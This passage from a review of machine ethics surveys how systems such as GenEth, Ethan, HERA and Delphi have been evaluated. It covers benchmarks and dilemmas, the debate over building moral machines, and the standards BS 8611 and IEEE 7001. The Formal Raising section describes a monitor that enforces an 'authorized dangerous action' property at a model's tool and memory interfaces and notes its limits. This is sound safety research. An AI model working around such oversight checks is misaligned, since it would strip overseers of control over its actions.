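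The reply is reasonable for a research model that only predicts what people would say. It no longer holds once another program uses the verdicts to choose actions, because the predictions then function as norms. Like GenEth's ethical Turing test, Delphi's tests measure only agreement on the questions asked. People can read the principle behind a GenEth verdict, whereas Delphi provides only verdicts, which may change with the wording of the question.

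### Formal Raising

A formal reasoner could give a language model some of the explicit structure it lacks. *Formal Raising* proposes this as an extension of "model raising", the idea that a model should acquire values from the start of training. Developers would write selected values as formal properties and use them throughout training and when the model acts.

So far, the working part is a small demonstration program in C that contains no language model. Each property has a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 50 for telling the truth and 40 for privacy. The program compares two actions by counting their violations, starting at the highest priority, much as Ethan does. If an attacker asks where someone is hiding, the program ranks a lie above the truth without needing a special exception, because the truth endangers a life.

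The program adds two features to Ethan's method. It reports ties so that a person can decide or add a property. It also lets developers mark a property as "hard", which makes it override every ordinary property, whatever their priorities. In the published example, non-discrimination is hard but protecting life is not, so the program would let someone die to avoid an action labelled as discriminatory. The priorities are only illustrative, but the example shows how one setting can have a consequence that its designers probably did not want.

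In the remaining work, which is still only planned, the reasoner could label training examples, rank a model's proposed actions or turn unresolved cases into harder training tasks. A language model could also translate policy documents into draft properties. Formal tools would check these drafts for contradictions, and human experts would have to approve them. This would use the language model for a task it does well without treating its confidence as proof. Because a mistranslated rule can pass a consistency check, the experts would remain the main safeguard.

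*Formal Raising* considers it unrealistic, with current techniques, to verify the internal workings of arbitrary language models. It instead suggests checking the points where a model affects something outside itself, such as its use of tools or changes to its memory. One proposed property is

always (dangerous_action → authorized)

A monitor could enforce this without interpreting the model's internal state if it can stop the action in time. But some other component has to identify dangerous actions. That may be easy for a command that deletes a hospital's records and much harder for a message that pressures a patient into agreeing to treatment.

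## How many systems have been tested or used

Researchers have described dozens of machines that reason about ethics but have formally evaluated only about half of them. Most published tests took place in simulations or laboratories.

### What the surveys counted

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) made the most systematic count in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, finding 49 papers that describe 48 machines. They searched eight library databases, which returned 706 results, presumably with some duplicates, and selected 37 papers. They found the rest by checking related work and other papers by the same first authors until there was nothing more to add.

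Tolmeijer and colleagues included a paper if ethical behaviour was its main subject and it gave enough detail for someone to implement the system. They left out purely theoretical work, books and theses. They kept only the most comprehensive paper when an author had described similar systems in several. Their table of results has 50 entries because one paper describes two programs.

| How the researchers evaluated the system | Entries |
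|---|---|
| Not at all | 11 |
| Informally, usually with a few example scenarios | 14 |
| By testing it against the views of experts or other people, or against laws | 15 |
| By formal proof or model checking | 9 |
| By both a test and a proof | 1 |

Tolmeijer and colleagues write that "over half" of the authors provided no evaluation or only an informal one, but the figure in the table is exactly half. An example scenario can show that a program runs and gives the expected answer once, but it shows little about how often the program would give a bad answer in other scenarios.

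Few of the systems were ready for anyone but their developers to use. Only 27% processed their input automatically, and the rest required the user to prepare at least some of it by hand. About one in five had a user interface, and authors rarely published their code.

Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, from the same year, compares ten implementations but gives no procedure for selecting them. Three had a user study, five had a simulation and four had neither. The comparison has no column for formal verification, so Ethan is among the four even though its designers had checked its choices exhaustively.

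In 2025 Zhong and colleagues found that nearly 50% of the top-down papers they examined had no evaluation. Most of the bottom-up papers had one, typically a comparison with people's moral judgments. Zhong and colleagues suspect that many top-down ideas are not complete enough to run. They describe their selection as representative rather than exhaustive, so the figure may not hold for the whole field.

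The two larger surveys agree more closely than their wording suggests. Tolmeijer and colleagues count a discussion of example scenarios as an informal evaluation, while Zhong and colleagues do not count it as an evaluation. In the 2020 table, 15 of the 30 top-down entries had an informal evaluation or none, which is close to the 2025 figure. This agreement is only weak confirmation, since the surveys cover many of the same papers.

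### Why nobody can rank the systems

GenEth's answers matched 88% of those given by ethicists, Winfield's robot rescued at least one of two proxy humans in 58% of runs, and a model checker proved that Ethan follows its policy. These results use different measures, so they cannot show which system reasons best.

Researchers usually test a system against the ethical theory they built into it, so a utilitarian program that pushes a man off a bridge to save more lives and a Kantian program that refuses can both pass.

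Researchers also make up their own test problems. According to *A Use Case Library for Machine Ethics* (2026), a project proposal on Louise Dennis's university web page, researchers have tested most systems on only one or two simple problems. These range from giving a girl flowers to choosing between baking someone a cake and killing them.

Giving every system the same problem would not be simple either. Suppose a patient refuses medicine. GenEth needs a score for each duty, HERA a causal model with utilities, and Ethan a list of the principles each plan violates. Someone has to translate the story into each form, and may settle the hardest moral questions in doing so. If two systems then disagreed, the cause could be the translators' choices rather than the systems' reasoning.

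The systems also produce different kinds of answer. HERA can permit several actions, GenEth says which of two is preferable, and Ethan selects one plan. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan complain in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* that it is rarely clear which of these abilities existing benchmarks measure.

They add that the right answer may depend on who will act. In one of their examples, Hal is diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and will die unless he breaks into Carla's house and takes hers. What is right for a person may not be right for a machine, so deciding what to advise Hal is a different question from deciding whether a robot should break in itself.

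Many test problems have no agreed answer. Tolmeijer and colleagues find a weakness in each of three possible standards: public opinion, expert opinion and the law. The public can accept something terrible, as large parts of the world once accepted slavery. Experts in ethics disagree on fundamental questions. The law doesn't cover most everyday morality, such as ordinary lying.

### The trouble with dilemmas

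Nallur found in 2020 that researchers most often evaluated their systems on ethical dilemmas, especially the trolley problem. Another dilemma was the burning room, in which a robot must decide whether to risk destroying itself to save an object without knowing how much the owner values the object.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that using moral dilemmas to test machines is a misuse of philosophical thought experiments. Its main example is the use of trolley problems for driverless cars. Philosophers often design a dilemma to expose a weakness in a theory, such as one in which a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy person for organs. A dilemma can expose a weakness even if there is no agreed solution, but it needs an agreed solution to be used as a test.

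Dennis and colleagues think dilemmas have also distracted researchers from basic competence. People who might put a robot in a home mainly need to know whether it would interrupt its work to stop a child from falling down the stairs. Tolmeijer and colleagues similarly say that people and experts largely agree about ordinary situations, so evaluation is more feasible if machines don't handle the hard cases.

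Nallur accepts that the set of dilemmas is narrow and may reflect the biases of the technologists who use it, but he expects engineers to keep using dilemmas until somebody proposes another objective test. That helps explain why engineers use them, but it is less convincing as a justification. If reasonable people disagree about the trolley problem, a program's answer can show which theory the program follows, but not whether it reasons well.

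### Shared problems and tools

The first attempt at a common collection came from master's students at the University of Bergen, with help from Dennis and Marija Slavkovik. Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018), in *Cake, death, and trolleys*, describe a searchable online repository, which they initially filled by looking through the literature. They divide dilemmas into three kinds:

- Dilemmas from moral philosophy, such as the trolley problem. Bjørgen and colleagues consider these less useful as benchmarks.
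- Common-sense dilemmas, such as the choice between baking a cake and killing someone, which are easy for people but not for machines.
- Dilemmas that arise only for machines. A lorry that takes control from its driver when people are in its path could prevent a terrorist attack. It would also let robbers stop the lorry by standing in front of it.

The repository depended on other researchers to contribute dilemmas and formal versions of them. Dennis and colleagues later noted that nobody had assessed how useful the examples were or put them into a form that a program could use directly. *A Use Case Library for Machine Ethics* reports that by January 2026 the collection was "no longer readily available". It proposes a replacement with a standard template for each problem, and perhaps a comparison of existing systems on the same problems.

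*Ethical Smart Grid* (Scheirlinck, Chaput and Hassas, 2023) provides an open-source simulated world for agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent represents an inhabitant of a local electricity network and decides how much energy to consume or share. Developers can compare how well different learning methods balance an agent's own comfort against values such as a fair distribution of comfort. The comparison only covers learning agents in this one setting, and Ethan or HERA would need substantial changes to be tested in it.

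The simulator is still maintained but seems to have few users. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *Ethical Smart Grid*, a page of statistics on the software, recorded 20 downloads in the previous month from the main repository for Python packages. It listed no other packages that depended on the simulator. The developers had accepted two changes to the code in the past year.

In 2023, Akintunde and colleagues proposed a testing framework that generates its own test cases. According to Zhong and colleagues, one algorithm produces the cases, an analyser examines the results, and a third component learns a model of an ethical theory and adjusts it in response to feedback. The main weakness of a fixed collection of cases is that it misses situations nobody thought to write down, and generated cases could cover some of these. Somebody would still have to judge the answers, and the learned model could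 pick up that person's mistakes.

Zhong and colleagues report that many such resources have yet to become popular. Dennis and colleagues know of nobody outside the development teams who uses any of the machine ethics collections they review, including Ethical Smart Grid. Shared datasets have become popular mainly among researchers who evaluate language models, where the test questions are text that every model can process.

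### How far the six systems have come

The table shows where researchers tested the six systems, how Tolmeijer and colleagues classified the evaluations, and whether Nallur found public code. Both surveys date from 2020.

| System | Setting of published tests | Evaluation (Tolmeijer and colleagues) | Public code (Nallur) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor, weapons | Simulated aircraft | Example scenarios | Not compared |
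| Ethical governor, healthcare | Humanoid robot in acted sessions, shown to older people on video | Test with non-experts | No |
| GenEth | Questions for ethicists; a real Nao robot as an elder-care assistant | Test with experts | Yes, for the elder-care robot |
| Consequence engine | Small robots in an arena, with other robots in place of people | Test against laws, presumably Asimov's | Yes, for the Nao version |
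| Ethan | Hypothetical aircraft with fixed sets of plans | Model checking | No |
| HERA | Prototype robot; videos of a robot explaining its decisions | None | Yes |
| DCEC | Simulated trolley problems | Logical proof | Not compared |

The surveys disagree about whether HERA has been evaluated. Tolmeijer and colleagues list no evaluation for the 2017 paper, while Nallur lists both a user study and simulations for the same paper. The number of tested systems therefore depends on how each survey defines a test.

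Code that was public in 2020 may no longer be maintained. The clearest evidence of maintenance is Dennis's 2021 statement about MCAPL, the framework behind Ethan. That statement also qualifies Nallur's "no" for Ethan, because other researchers could obtain the underlying tools even if the aircraft examples were not public.

Outsiders have mostly reused ideas and examples rather than finished programs. Cardoso's group built a general-purpose governor on the same principle as Arkin's, and Dyoub and Lisi borrowed a dilemma from MedEthEx. When a second group did work on the software, members of the original team usually took part. Such collaborations improve a system but are not independent tests of it. For example, Winfield helped rewrite the consequence engine for model checking, and two of HERA's designers worked on Juno.

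None of these tests placed a system in routine service. The healthcare governor came closest to its intended users, but only through recordings. According to Nallur, MedEthEx was a proof of concept that nobody tested with users in a working environment. The Andersons' website, Machine Ethics, gives "deployment" as the last of four stages in their method, but the projects it lists since 2004 are research projects and events.

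Academic papers might not reveal commercial uses, because companies have reasons to keep their software secret. Dennis and colleagues say that developers of driverless vehicles, service robots and chatbots often claim that their products do some form of ethical reasoning. Without an agreed test, customers have little way to check these claims.

### Whether anyone should build them

Some philosophers think that such machines should not reach the market for now. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2019) examine the benefits that machine ethicists promise, including preventing harm, earning public trust, preventing immoral use, reasoning better than people and improving our understanding of human morality.

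Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find none of these reasons sufficient. On preventing harm, for example, they argue that a machine can be safe without being a moral agent. They place the burden of proof on machine ethicists and conclude that development of commercial moral machines should not continue until someone has met it.

In *Making Moral Machines*, Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan (2021) reply that there are, on balance, strong reasons to continue developing these machines responsibly. They want to replace blanket arguments for or against the machines with a discussion of which kinds are appropriate, in which contexts and for which purposes.

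Tolmeijer and colleagues address a narrower objection, that a machine should not act by itself where people disagree about what is right. They answer that deciding not to act is also a moral decision. Not using the machines would also mean losing their benefits, such as preventing accidents, which driverless cars might do.

But the benefits of driverless cars do not show that the cars need explicit ethical reasoning. A car could prevent most of those accidents as an implicit ethical agent, simply by braking in time. To answer van Wynsberghe and Robbins, researchers would have to compare a machine that has an ethical reasoner with a well-designed machine that lacks one, in a setting where the difference matters. The surveys suggest that such evidence is scarce. The strongest case for explicit reasoning is still Dennis and Slavkovik's argument that some settings are too unpredictable for designers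 to settle every choice in advance.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also mention a compromise in which the program only supports a person's decision. It could summarise the facts, list the possible actions or recommend one. MedEthEx works this way. The person can reject bad advice, though a busy health worker may not always examine it closely.

### Standards for products

Two published standards are relevant to any company that wants to sell such a machine. BS 8611, the British standard from 2016, asks designers to carry out an ethical risk assessment, much like a safety assessment. They identify ethical hazards, such as deception or loss of privacy, judge how serious each risk is and find ways to reduce it. The standard does not require the robot to reason about ethics.

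IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. A user may want the robot to explain what it just did, while an investigator needs a record of what happened before an accident. People can use the standard to specify or assess a level of transparency, but it does not set one level for every product.

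Some features of the research systems, such as the Asimov-based robot's recorder and HERA's reports of violated conditions, could help a manufacturer meet such requirements. But a transparent system can still make bad decisions. For example, the smart home that did not evacuate its residents from the fire could have explained that decision completely and accurately.
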